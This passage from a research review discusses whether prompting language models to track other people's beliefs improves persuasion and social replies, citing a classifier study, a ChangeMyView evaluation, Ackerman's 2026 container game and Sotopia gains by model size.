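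Han and colleagues' classifier picked the partner's exact attitude from five options only 59.6% of the time, yet the persuader did almost as well with these predictions as with the true attitudes. A rough idea of what the partner thinks may be enough, or the attitude ratings may have helped for a reason unrelated to their accuracy, such as making the persuader concentrate on one objection at a time. Shuffling the ratings between claims would distinguish these explanations, but none of the studies described here deliberately gave a model wrong information about the other person.

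With free text, researchers must also decide who judges whether a reply is better. Of the gains described here, only the one in the 2024 ChangeMyView study was judged by people reading the replies, and they rated only the reasoning. A convincing test would have posters compare replies written with correct, wrong and irrelevant notes, without knowing which was which.

### Whether the strongest models still benefit

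These methods may help less as models improve, because a reasoning model can take the extra steps without a prompt. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) gives some support to this with a game in which the player reads about people moving objects between containers and leaving and re-entering a room. Someone then has to name what is in one container, and the player can tell someone the answer, ask for it or do nothing. The player loses half a point for telling or asking, so a good player tells only when a teammate is mistaken and asks only when it lacks the information.

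Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones tracked other players' knowledge about as well as ten human volunteers. But even the recent models couldn't reliably recognize when they lacked information and should ask for it. When they could write out their reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on everything tested. They often copied the relevant events into their reasoning before deciding, which is similar to the task in SimToM's first prompt.

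A model that already does this has less to gain from a perspective prompt, but reasoning models don't always do it, as GPT-5's low scores on SimpleToM's applied questions showed. Model size doesn't reliably predict the gain either. On Sotopia's hardest scenes, the mental-state notes raised GPT-5-nano's score by 0.66 points, compared with 0.34 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B.

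The benefit is smaller when a model already scores near the top of a test, as GPT-4 did on BigToM. Open-ended replies have no top score, so a strong model could still improve by considering the poster more carefully. None of these prompting comparisons includes a leading model from 2026, so it is unclear how much such a model would gain from notes on the poster when answering a post like the one about family loans.
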